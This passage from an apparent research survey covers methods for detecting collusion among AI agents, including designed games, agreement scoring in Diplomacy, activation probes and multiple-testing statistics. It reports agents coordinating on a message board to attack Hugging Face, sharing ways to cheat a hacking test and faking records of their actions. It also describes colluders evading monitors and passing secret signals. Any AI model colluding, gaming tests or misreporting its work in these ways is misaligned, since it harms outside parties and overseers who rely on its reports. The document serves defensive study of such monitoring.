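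Detection also requires many games. Mazrooei and colleagues repeated one analysis with 100,000 hands per trio and got similar rankings. That number is reasonable for online poker, where professionals often play over 400,000 hands a year. But the width of a confidence interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so with 10,000 hands per trio, the interval of ±15 would grow to about ±150, larger than the strong colluders' score. Games with less luck would require fewer rounds, but experiments with language agents often have only a few dozen.

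In games that are not zero-sum, the two scores can also give different results. Total impact might miss the colluders in Cleanup, who harmed the outsiders but barely gained, because it measures only the members' effects on themselves and each other. Marginal impact should be more useful, since partners who spare each other and attack everyone else treat each other unusually well.

### Games that reveal allies

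Xu, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, design a series of games that allies would play differently from agents who are not allied. They assume that an operator can choose the games' payoffs. They also assume that the members of a coalition share their payoffs, so the coalition acts like one player maximising their total.

The simplest design is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents, x and y. Any other agents have only one possible action and get 0. In each cell, x's payoff comes first.

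| | y cooperates | y defects |
|---|---|---|
| x cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| x defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The operator proposes that two agents, x and y, both defect, and watches whether either departs from this. If they are not in the same coalition, mutual defection is an equilibrium and neither will switch, because an agent that cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1. If they are in the same coalition, both will cooperate, because this raises their total from 2 to 6.

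Testing every pair in this way takes $n(n-1)/2$ games for $n$ agents. The operator can use fewer games by combining several dilemmas into one game. Each agent chooses separately in each dilemma it belongs to and receives the sum of its payoffs. If every agent defects in every dilemma, none of the pairs are allied. If any agent cooperates, at least one pair is allied, and the operator can find it by testing half the pairs, then half of those that remain, and so on.

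Xu and colleagues call this algorithm Iterative Grouping. They illustrate it with six agents: 1, 2 and 4 form a coalition, 3 and 6 form another, and 5 is alone. The operator does not know these groupings and begins by looking for agent 1's allies.

| Game | Agents that play the dilemma with agent 1 | Does anyone depart? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Agent 1 has an ally |
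| 2 | 2, 3 | Yes | 2 or 3 is an ally |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | 2 is an ally |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | There is another ally |
| 5 | 3, 4 | Yes | 3 or 4 is an ally |
| 6 | 3 | No | 4 is an ally |
| 7 | 3, 5, 6 | No | There are no more allies |

After seven games, the operator knows that agent 1's coalition is {1, 2, 4}. The algorithm then does the same for the other agents.

Xu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than Iterative Grouping if the operator learns only whether someone departed. Each game then gives a yes-or-no answer, which at best halves the number of possible coalition structures. With six agents and 203 structures, the operator needs at least eight games in the worst case. In general, the operator needs at least $n \log_2 n - O(n \log_2 \log_2 n)$ games, where the second term grows more slowly than the first. Iterative Grouping needs at most $n \log_2 n +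 3n$.

With 100 agents, this upper limit is 964 games, compared with 4,950 for testing every pair. In small groups, the algorithm saves few games or none. As written, it uses 16 games in the six-agent example, one more than testing all 15 pairs, although it could skip three by not rechecking finished coalitions. Most experiments on collusion between language agents have three to eight agents, so testing every pair would usually be simpler.

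### Watching each agent separately

An operator can often see which agents departed from the proposed strategies, not just whether anyone did. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2025) uses this information in a simpler game. Agent $j$ can either give up 1 unit of payoff so that agent $i$ gains 2, or do nothing. The operator proposes that $j$ do nothing. Agent $j$ has no reason to help an agent outside its coalition, but it will help an ally, because the coalition gains 1 overall.

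All the agents can play such games at the same time. Suppose there are four agents and the coalitions are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. In the first round, every agent can help each agent with a lower number. Agents 3 and 4 depart from the proposal but agent 2 does not, so the operator learns that 3 has an ally among 1 and 2, and that 4 has an ally among 1, 2 and 3. In the second round, agents 3 and 4 can help only agent 1. Only agent 4 does, so agent 1 is 4's ally and agent 2 must be 3's.

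This method takes at most $\log_2 n + 2$ rounds, so eight rounds are enough for 100 agents. The lower bound is $\log_2 n - O(\log \log n)$ rounds, because $n$ agents provide at most $n$ bits in each round.

Both bounds assume that the operator sees only whether an agent departed from the proposal, not what it did instead. An experimenter running the game will normally have a full log of the agents' actions. In the first round of the example, the log would show agent 4 giving up some of its own payoff to help agent 1, and agent 3 doing the same for agent 2, which reveals both coalitions. With rational agents and a full log, one round would therefore be enough to identify the coalitions among any number of agents.

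An operator may not be free to invent games, so both papers also consider auctions in which the operator can set each bidder's reserve price, the lowest price at which that bidder may buy. Suppose A values an item at 10 and B values it at 6, and the operator sets each bidder's reserve price equal to that bidder's value. If both bid honestly, A pays 10 and gains nothing. But if they are allies, B can bid 10 and A can bid 6. B then buys the item for 6 and passes it to A, and the pair gains 4.

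Auctions are less efficient because the operator can't choose who values each item most. When each auction yields one bit of information, Xu, Ling and Fang's algorithm needs up to about $4.16\,n \log_2 n$ auctions on average for $n$ bidders. In simulations with 1,000 bidders and a random number of coalitions, 19,510 auctions were enough to find the correct structure in 99 per cent of runs. The simulated bidders followed the theory exactly, and the auctioneer knew how much each of them valued every item.

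### Would language agents play along?

These methods rely on strong assumptions, and language agents may well violate most of them. For instance, honest agents may cooperate when the theory predicts they will defect, as copies of GPT-5.6 Luna often did in the experiment by Sinishaw and colleagues. The operator would conclude that these copies were in a coalition, although they had made no agreement.

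Colluders may also not care about each other's payoffs. Two agents in Liar's Bar might agree not to challenge each other because each expects the agreement to help its own score, but refuse to give up 1 point so that the other gains 2 in an unrelated game. A pact to fix prices could be similarly limited. The designed games test whether agents care about each other's payoffs, not whether they coordinate on a particular task. Conversely, agents that openly belong to the same company might care about each other's payoffs without harming anybody.

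Even occasional mistakes could cause serious problems for Iterative Grouping. If each answer is correct 95 per cent of the time, the probability that all seven answers in the table are correct is $0.95^7$, or about 70 per cent. Grouped tests also make false alarms more likely. If each honest pair has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating, independently of the others, a test of agent 1 with five strangers has a 23 per cent chance of a false alarm. With a few language agents, it would be safer to test each pair several times.

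The 2024 version of *Deviate or Not* lists several of these problems as open questions, including agents that are not fully rational, noisy observations, coalitions that change over time and agents that know about the test. A coalition that recognises the dilemma can defect in it and keep colluding elsewhere. The best safeguard might be to make the test look like part of the normal task, though this limits the operator's choice of payoffs.

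An experimenter could control for friendliness by running the same games with agents that have had no chance to form a pact. If these agents help each other 40 per cent of the time and the suspected colluders do so 90 per cent of the time, the difference is some evidence of collusion, even though neither group is rational in the sense the theory requires.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each try to control most of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private pairs and then all submit their moves at once, and their promises are not binding. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to detect agreements in the players' messages and estimate whether the players will keep them.

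One method is to draw a network of the players with a link for each agreement, rather than divide them into separate coalitions. In Diplomacy, for example, Italy can then have one agreement with Austria and another with France. Each agreement specifies one unit from each player and what those units will do. The network can change every round.

In the first stage, GPT-4o lists the places that two players mentioned in their conversation. A smaller language model from CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent, predicts each unit's next move before and after the conversation. If the predicted chance that an Italian fleet will move to the eastern Mediterranean rises from 20 to 80 per cent after Italy talks to Austria, and they mentioned that area, they have probably agreed on the move. A simple statistical classifier makes the final decision.

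The second stage scores whether the agreement is worth honouring. For each player, Kulkarni and colleagues multiply the value of the agreement by the player's estimate of how likely the other is to honour it. They then multiply the two players' results. With invented numbers, suppose the agreement is worth 0.8 to Italy, which thinks Austria is 90 per cent likely to honour it, and 0.5 to Austria, which thinks Italy is 60 per cent likely to do so. The score is

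$$(0.8 \times 0.9) \times (0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.216.$$

The values come from another CICERO model, which simulates what all the players would do if these two kept their agreement. The estimates of whether the other player will keep it are based only on the conversation between the two, because neither knows what the other has promised elsewhere.

### How well the Diplomacy method worked

The data came from 140 online games between people. Kulkarni and colleagues labelled five by hand, which gave them 16,962 cases, each concerning one unit and one pair of players in one round. Only 444, or 2.6 per cent, involved an agreement. The researchers trained the classifier on 80 per cent of the labelled data and tested it on the rest.

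| Method | Share of detected agreements that were real | Share of real agreements detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 26% | 47% |
| Predicted moves alone | 43% | 45% |
| Both together | 63% | 48% |

Combining the methods mainly reduced false alarms. The combined method still missed about half the agreements, and more than a third of those it reported were not real. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.55, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might do considerably better.

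Kulkarni and colleagues then used the combined method to label the other games. It detected 11,008 agreements, and the players made the agreed move in 8,344 (76 per cent) of them. To test the second stage, the researchers compared each of 7,434 agreements with alternatives involving the same units. The actual agreement scored highest in 74 per cent of the cases where the player honoured it and in 26 per cent of the cases where the player broke it. A ranking based only on the strategic value of the moves hardly separated honoured from broken agreements.

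The score therefore predicts whether players will keep their word, but the reason is less clear. The score uses a model that predicts players' moves from their conversations, and an agreement counts as honoured if the player makes the agreed move, so that model alone might account for most of the success. The comparison with strategic value alone does not rule this out. Most of the test agreements also came from the imperfect first stage, which uses the same model.

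The method could help separate language agents' serious plans from what Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An experimenter would need a model that predicts moves in the new game, although rerunning the agents with and without a conversation could work instead. But finding an agreement does not establish collusion, since alliances are a legitimate part of Diplomacy.

The method also assumes that the observer can read every channel the players use. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) avoids this assumption by looking for colluding pairs in the agents' internal activations, but it requires all the agents to run the same model.

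### Choosing a method

The three methods need different kinds of access, which will often decide the choice.

| | Collusion table | Designed games | Agreement scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst must have | Complete game records, payoffs and a good value function | Control over the payoffs, and agents that share payoffs within a coalition | All private messages, moves and models of the game |
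| Coalitions covered | Pairs | Separate coalitions of any size | Agreements between pairs, including several per player |
| Games needed | 100,000 hands per trio were enough in poker | About $n \log_2 n$ with one bit per game, or $\log_2 n$ with one bit per agent | One round of negotiation, after training on many games |
| Likely false alarms | Players who help others by accident | Honest agents that cooperate out of habit or friendliness | Discussions that did not lead to an agreement, and legitimate agreements |
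| Likely misses | Colluders who gain little or lose money | Colluders who recognise the test or collude only on one task | Vague agreements and hidden channels |

The numbers of games are not directly comparable, because a poker hand involves a lot of luck, while the theory of designed games assumes that agents always respond perfectly. In theory, four rounds could be enough for a group of five agents, but an experimenter would have to repeat them to learn how consistently real agents behave.

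An operator could also combine the first two methods. It could use a collusion table to choose a few suspicious pairs, then test these and some randomly chosen pairs in games where one agent can give up some of its own reward to help another. Accidental colluders might rank high in the table, but they should help a stranger as readily as their supposed partner. If a suspicious pair help each other much more than they help anyone else, this would be good evidence of an alliance. A pair that passes might still be colluding on the original task, so this test alone could not clear it.

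## What do messages and model activations add to evidence from actions?

Players can help each other without any agreement, as the accidental colluders in the poker experiment did. Messages can show that an agreement existed and who took part. But agents sometimes write things they never act on, and sometimes act together without writing anything suspicious. Some researchers therefore also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes.

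### Counting the agents in the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face began in July 2026, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The attacking agents coordinated on a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

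The messages revealed connections between agents that would be hard to infer from the attack itself. One agent sent about 10 per cent of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. The messages and the agents' written reasoning also explain some behaviour that looks like poor strategy. For example, several agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that only the others could use.

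The two totals come from different methods. OpenAI looked for agents on the board by searching its transcripts for text that identified the board, and found 1,196 transcripts of one agent each. A match shows that an agent came across the board, but not that it contributed. METR looked for the attackers by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts. The model flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped, for example by searching for exposed passwords.

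About 500 agents therefore used the board without joining the attack. Some of them may still have colluded, because agents also used the board to share ways of cheating on the test. An investigator could reasonably count 700 colluders against Hugging Face and a larger number against the test, so the size of the coalition depends on which aim they are investigating.

What messages add also depends on which transcripts the investigator has. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the attack. METR searched this set for the agents who had written 15 messages about the attack and found only three, though OpenAI later found six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, so OpenAI supplied a bigger one.

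METR then repeated the check with 100 messages of all kinds. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The check is weaker evidence about the number of agents, because it could easily miss agents that wrote very little.

There are other reasons to treat the figure of 700 as approximate. The agents also communicated through other channels, although METR believes these carried only a small share of the relevant messages. Names on the board were not fully reliable, and one agent admitted to impersonating another by accident. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of the agent's actions. All the fakes that METR found were small tests, but it could have missed subtler ones. METR also found errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not rule out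 that the model gave a misleading account of an incident in which other copies of it took part.

### When messages mislead

Messages can make a group look better coordinated than it is, as in Nakamura and colleagues' "collusion on paper". On the OpenAI agents' board, agents could veto a plan or ask others to leave a shared resource alone, but agents did not always comply. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. Someone reading only the messages might conclude that the group had approved the plan.

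The opposite error is to clear agents because their messages look harmless. Rose and colleagues examined an environment in which two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault prevents them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway, which the researchers counted as collusion. Another language model read the agents' explanations and found an acknowledgement of collusion in only two of those rounds.

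Rose and colleagues say that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded. The count also includes rounds in which only one agent approved the work, but their definition of collusion requires at least two agents to take the harmful action.

Messages can also be harmless individually but harmful in combination. In one scenario that Rose and colleagues wrote, two stock analysts secretly want a committee to buy shares in a particular company. One praises the company and the other points out risks in its rivals. Both arguments are defensible, and only the analysts' private conversation reveals the plan.

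### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is being deceptive.

To train their probes, Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench. Its main part, CORE, has 50 scenarios from 17 fields. In each scenario, four agents discuss two options and vote. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver. In the collusive version, two members know that a major donor favours one patient, and they agree privately to argue for that patient on medical grounds. In the control version, nobody has a secret aim.

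The agents did not always collude when told to. Rose and colleagues dropped runs in which either agent in the pair did not vote for the assigned option or the pair's messages showed no sign of coordination. This left 36 of the 50 collusive runs.

The researchers recorded activations at the end of each agent's public messages, using five layers near the middle of the model. For each layer, they fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate colluders from honest agents. The weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction $d$. An agent with activations $z$ gets the score

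$$s = z \cdot d.$$

For example, suppose a model had only three activations, with $z = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $d = (0.6, -0.8, 0)$. The score would be $2 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times (-0.8) + 0.5 \times 0 = 2.0$. A higher score means the agent's activations look more like those of the colluders in the training data.

A serious problem is that the probe might detect the colluders' secret instruction rather than their collusion, because the instruction is already in their models' context when the researchers record the activations. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the scenarios and the instructions to make this less likely. They also trained a probe to distinguish two random groups of honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither group had a secret instruction, so this control doesn't test whether the probe detects the instruction. A better control would give some honest agents a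 secret instruction unrelated to collusion. The discarded runs might also help, since some of those agents ignored the instruction to collude.

### From individual scores to a judgement about the group

Rose and colleagues tested five ways of combining the evidence from the four agents:

- **Peak Suspicion** is the highest score in the group.
- **Deception Split** is the mean of the two highest scores minus the mean of the other two.
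- **Asymmetry Probe** is a classifier that uses the scores' variance, range and mean, together with the Deception Split.
- **Sorted Concatenation** orders the agents by score, joins their full lists of activations, compresses the result and gives it to a classifier.
- **Activation Alignment** ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs.

Some invented scores show how the first two differ.

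| What the agents are doing | Scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two collude | 2.0, 1.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| One deceives the others on its own | 2.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| All four collude | 1.9, 1.8, 1.8, 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Peak Suspicion can't distinguish a pair of colluders from a lone deceiver. Deception Split does somewhat better, but it misses a coalition that includes every agent.

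Both methods can be justified by a generalised likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit the best-fitting hypothesis in which some group colludes with how well they fit the hypothesis that nobody does. If honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed, and exactly one agent's score is raised by an unknown amount, this test is equivalent to checking whether Peak Suspicion exceeds a threshold. If two of the four agents' scores are raised by the same amount instead, it is equivalent to the same check on Deception Split. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the scores will generally not be independent, for instance because agents in the same discussion read the same messages.

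### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases

The researchers report accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if three collusive runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three control runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the collusive run scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

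On CORE, the researchers tested each probe on a field they had left out of its training. They then tested the probes on two other datasets, TRANSFER and STEGO, without retraining. TRANSFER has six kinds of task, including code review, stock analysis and news editing. STEGO is a blackjack game in which one player secretly passes information about the cards to another. The table gives the range across the five methods.

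| Model | CORE | TRANSFER | Best method on TRANSFER | STEGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | Deception Split | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | Asymmetry Probe | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | Asymmetry Probe | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | Activation Alignment | 0.40–0.99 |

The blackjack results are impressive because the messages contained so little evidence of collusion. Even with examples of collusion from CORE, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusive runs by reading the transcripts. But the best method differs between models, and an operator would have to choose a method in advance. Activation Alignment scored 0.99 on GPT-OSS's blackjack games but only 0.48 on Qwen's TRANSFER tasks.

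A good AUROC also does not guarantee a useful alarm. With a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms, the best method for Llama caught only 38 per cent of the collusive TRANSFER runs. If one group in 100 colluded, only about 28 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Even this may be optimistic, because TRANSFER has only 36 control runs. A single false alarm among them would be a rate of 2.8 per cent, and having none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent.

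Colluders were harder to detect in larger groups. On TRANSFER, with two colluders among eight Qwen agents instead of four, Deception Split fell from 0.88 to 0.58 and Peak Suspicion from 0.84 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. One likely reason is that a larger group has more honest agents that could score high by chance. All five methods were still almost perfect on blackjack.

Agents might also change their behaviour if they know about the monitoring. When Rose and colleagues told the Qwen agents that they were being evaluated, the agents still colluded, and Deception Split's average on unfamiliar tasks fell only from 0.89 to 0.82. They also cite later work by Das and co-authors, who found that probes still ranked runs well when colluders knew about the monitoring, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

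The results were much weaker when nobody had told the agents to collude. In the environment where agents approved work they could not check, Sorted Concatenation reached 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods did no better than guessing. This could mean that the probes mainly detect secret instructions, or that many of the approvals were not collusion. Either way, near-perfect scores on instructed colluders are not good evidence that a probe will catch agents that start colluding on their own.

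### Identifying members and monitoring several companies' agents

These methods judge whether a group colluded, not which of its members did. The highest-scoring agents are natural suspects, but the accuracy figures do not measure how often those agents are the colluders. A method could flag the right group because an honest member happened to score highly. Deception Split also relies on knowing how many colluders to look for.

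The monitor needs every agent's activations while the agents are running. A company can get these if it runs all the agents itself on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can also get them for its own agents, but its customers usually can't.

If the agents belong to different companies, perhaps no single company can see all the activations. Each company could score its own agent and send the result to a shared monitor. However, Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, so scores from different probes may not be comparable. The companies could instead report how unusual each score is compared with scores from honest runs of the same model. This might be enough for Peak Suspicion or Deception Split, but not for Activation Alignment or Sorted Concatenation, which need the full activations and assume that all the agents represent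 information in the same way.

The companies would also have to trust one another's reports, and a company that profits from its agent's collusion has a reason to report a low score. Messages are easier to monitor, because the operator of a shared marketplace can read those sent through its own channels without needing access to the companies' models.

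## What must an estimate contain to cover every possible coalition?

An experimenter with no suspects wants to know how much every group of agents could gain by acting together, and how much everyone else would lose. Ten agents can form 1,013 coalitions of two or more members, so measuring them all takes a lot of work. A single coalition's gain can also vary with what the other agents do.

### Gain, harm and the outsiders

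Let $\pi^0$ be the way all the agents behave in the baseline and $\pi^S$ the way they all behave when coalition $S$ colludes. The coalition gain and the harm to others are

$$G(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \big[U^i(\pi^S) - U^i(\pi^0)\big], \qquad H(S) = \sum_{j \in V} \big[U^j(\pi^0) - U^j(\pi^S)\big],$$

where $V$ contains the outsiders and anyone else who might lose, such as customers. An estimate needs both figures because neither determines the other. In Cleanup, the colluders ruined the outsiders' scores without clearly improving their own.

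Since $\pi^S$ covers every agent, the experimenter must say whether those outside $S$ behave as in the baseline or respond to the coalition. In the Cournot market with three sellers, the cartel of A and B gains 1/64 if C keeps its output fixed, but loses 1/72 if C adjusts. The gain is the right figure for a short episode that ends before C can react, and the loss is right for a long-running market.

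The outsiders may also be colluding among themselves. The table shows A and B's joint profit in a Cournot market with four sellers.

| | C and D compete | C and D form a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| A and B compete | 0.0800 | 0.1250 |
| A and B form a cartel | 0.0625 | 0.1111 |

A and B lose by forming a cartel, whatever C and D do. An analyst who compared 0.1111 with 0.0800 would conclude that A and B's cartel had gained 0.0311, but that increase came from C and D's cartel. Both sides of the comparison must therefore group the outsiders the same way.

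Whether a cartel is profitable can even depend on how the outsiders are grouped. With seven sellers, a cartel of five loses if the other two compete, but gains if the other two form a cartel of their own. In game theory, a partition function lists what every coalition earns in every coalition structure. Ten agents have 115,975 coalition structures. Pairing each of the 1,013 coalitions with every possible grouping of its outsiders gives 351,125 quantities to estimate.

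### Replacing one member at a time

The coalition gain does not show how much each member contributed, or how much of the gain depended on their acting together. An experimenter can find out by replacing the members' strategies, one at a time, with baseline behaviour. Suppose A and B always name each other in the three-person majority game, while C names at random.

| Who uses the pact strategy | Joint payoff of A and B |
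|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only A | 3/8 |
| Only B | 3/8 |
| Both | 1 |

If A always names B while B and C still choose at random, A's expected payoff stays at 0, as shown earlier. B gets 1/2 whenever it names A and half the time it names C, so its expected payoff is $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac38$.

The two separate effects add up to 3/4, but the pair earns 1 when both use the pact strategy. The difference is the interaction:

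$$1 - \tfrac38 - \tfrac38 = \tfrac14.$$

A quarter of the gain therefore arises only when both take part. The separate effects depend on C's behaviour. If C always named A, A's strategy alone would be worth 1/2 and B's alone 1/4, but the interaction would still be 1/4.

The same method works for larger coalitions. Let $v(T)$ be the whole coalition's joint payoff when only the members in $T$ use their suspect strategies. With three members, the part of the gain that needs all three is

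$$d(ABC) = v(ABC) - v(AB) - v(AC) - v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) - v(\varnothing),$$

where $v(\varnothing)$ is the baseline. If the baseline and the single replacements give 0, each pair gives 2 and all three give 9, then each pair contributes 2 and the trio contributes a further 3. Terms of this kind are known as Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi, and together they add up to the coalition gain.

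Dividends also help when suspected coalitions overlap. If A and B collude in a group of ten agents, 255 larger coalitions contain them both, and many of these will show a joint gain too. The dividend of A, B and E is 0 if E contributes nothing, so the experimenter can leave E out.

This precision requires many episodes, because the dividend of a coalition of $k$ members is calculated from $2^k$ versions of the experiment and combines the errors of all of them. Suppose the effect is half a standard deviation of the joint payoff, and the experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Comparing a coalition's payoff with the baseline takes about 100 episodes, 50 of each. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 400 episodes in total for a pair and 1,600 for a trio.

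Members can produce an interaction without agreeing on anything. A and B would produce the same 1/4 whether they had exchanged promises, their operators had separately told each to name the other, or both had fallen into the habit by chance. If A and B promise that each will take 1 point from C, and neither needs the other's help, their effects add up and there is no interaction, even though they agreed.

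With language agents, the remaining member may also react to the replacement. If B punishes the honest agent that has taken A's place, the "only B" result includes the harm from that punishment, so B's response is worth recording, as with the forced price cuts.

### Why pairs are not enough

Testing only pairs would take much less work, since ten agents form only 45 pairs, but three agents can coordinate perfectly without any sign of it in a pair. Suppose A, B and C each choose 0 or 1 and secretly follow one of four plans, picked at random each round.

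| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C's choice is the exclusive-or of the other two, which means that it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the agents produce all four combinations equally often, exactly as if they were tossing coins. The dependence appears only when all three choices are compared. One measure of it is total correlation,

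$$TC = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1, \ldots, X_n),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Each choice has 1 bit of entropy, but the four equally likely plans have only 2 bits, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Such a plan can be profitable. Suppose D pays the group 1 point when the number of 1s is even and collects 1 point when it is odd. The group wins every round if all three members follow the plan, but only breaks even on average if one or all of them choose at random. The gain therefore requires all three, and an experimenter who tested only single agents and pairs would miss it.

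Total correlation can't distinguish this plan from imitation. If three agents all copy the same coin toss, their total correlation is 2 bits, higher than with the secret plan. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend separating redundant information, which several agents each provide, from synergistic information, which they provide only jointly. They discuss O-information, which summarises the balance between the two. It is +1 bit for the three imitators and −1 bit for the secret plan.

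The full decomposition grows so quickly that Riedl and Rosas call it intractable for six or more variables. Researchers instead examine small subsets, such as all trios, or calculate a summary. Synergy is also a poor definition of collusion, because sellers who agree on a single price behave redundantly, while an honest team that divides its work may show a lot of synergy.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied a test for trios to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. For each trio, Riedl measured how much better all three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error than the best pair's did. The typical improvement was about zero in two of three conditions and slightly positive in the third. Riedl attributes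 the positive result to short-lived correlations.

This suggests that pairs may often be enough, but it is weak evidence about collusion because the agents had no channel for making a pact. The test also used the median over all 120 trios in a group, which one colluding trio would hardly change. To find that trio, an experimenter would have to look at the highest score, but some trio will have a high score by chance.

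### Testing a thousand coalitions

If none of ten agents is colluding and an experimenter tests all 1,013 possible coalitions at the 5 per cent level, about 51 will test positive for collusion. Because the coalitions overlap, these false positives may well involve the same few agents, and that repetition would make the false positives look more convincing.

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each coalition must then pass at a level of about 0.005 per cent, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5 per cent. The number of episodes needed for one test is approximately

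$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{d}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the gain in standard deviations, $z_\alpha$ depends on the level of the test and $z_\beta$ on the chance of detecting a real gain. For a gain of half a standard deviation and an 80 per cent chance of detection, one uncorrected test needs $((1.645 + 0.842)/0.5)^2 \approx 25$ episodes. With the correction, it needs $((3.894 + 0.842)/0.5)^2 \approx 90$. Both figures assume that the experimenter knows the baseline exactly. If it comes from an equal number of baseline episodes, each side needs twice as many.

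The correction therefore requires fairly few extra episodes. Even testing all 351,125 combinations of coalitions and outsider groupings would raise the requirement only from 90 episodes to about 143. Whether the tests can share data matters more. The experimenter can search one record of 90 episodes for signs of all 1,013 coalitions, but making each coalition collude in turn and measuring its gain would take 1,013 × 90 = 91,170 episodes.

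The formula also assumes that average payoffs follow a normal distribution, which may be badly wrong for such rare events. The experimenter can instead shuffle the data many times and count how often a shuffle produces an equally large gain, but reaching a level of 0.005 per cent this way takes at least 20,000 shuffles. It is better to record the largest gain of any coalition in each shuffle and compare the largest gain in the real data with these maximums, which accounts for the overlap between coalitions.

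Pooling results across groups cannot identify which groups were coordinating, even if one accepts the pooled result. In one of Riedl's tests, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups were significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than chance alone should produce if the test is well calibrated, yet combining the results of all the groups gave a p-value below $10^{-16}$.

### The largest gain is usually too large

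If the experimenter picks the coalition with the largest estimated gain, that estimate will tend to be too high, even if the coalition passes a corrected test. Suppose no coalition gains anything and the experimenter estimates each of the 1,013 gains from 25 episodes. If the estimates were independent, the largest would average about 0.65 standard deviations, which is more than the half standard deviation the experiment was designed to detect. Overlap between the coalitions reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

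Choosing suspect coalitions in one set of episodes and measuring their gains in another keeps selection from inflating the estimates. If experimenters carry forward the ten highest-ranking coalitions, they need to correct for only ten tests, and about 47 fresh episodes are enough to detect a gain of half a standard deviation. The new estimates will usually be lower than those from the first set.

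Fresh episodes help only if the same coalition forms again. In the majority game, A and B might collude in one episode and B and C in the next. The experimenter could then test whether any pair colludes more often than expected by chance, or fix the agents' roles and memories so that the same coalition is likely to form again.

### A limit on every coalition's gain

Instead of measuring what each coalition does, one can calculate what the most successful coalition could gain. Liu and colleagues define the minimum average-strong equilibrium as the joint behaviour that makes this gain as small as possible:

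$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{S} \; \max_{\hat a_S} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[U_i(\hat a_S, a_{-S}) - U_i(a)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each combination of actions, so the players may coordinate through a shared signal. A coalition $S$ can switch to any joint action $\hat a_S$ while the other players keep following $\pi$. The formula averages its members' gains, and a single player counts as a coalition of one.

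In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, some coalition can gain 0.4 per member under both mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The best compromise is to use a shared signal that picks one player to defect, with equal probability, while the other cooperates. Each player then expects 0.5. Either player could raise this to 0.6 by always defecting, and the pair could get 0.6 each by both cooperating, so no coalition can gain more than 0.1 per member.

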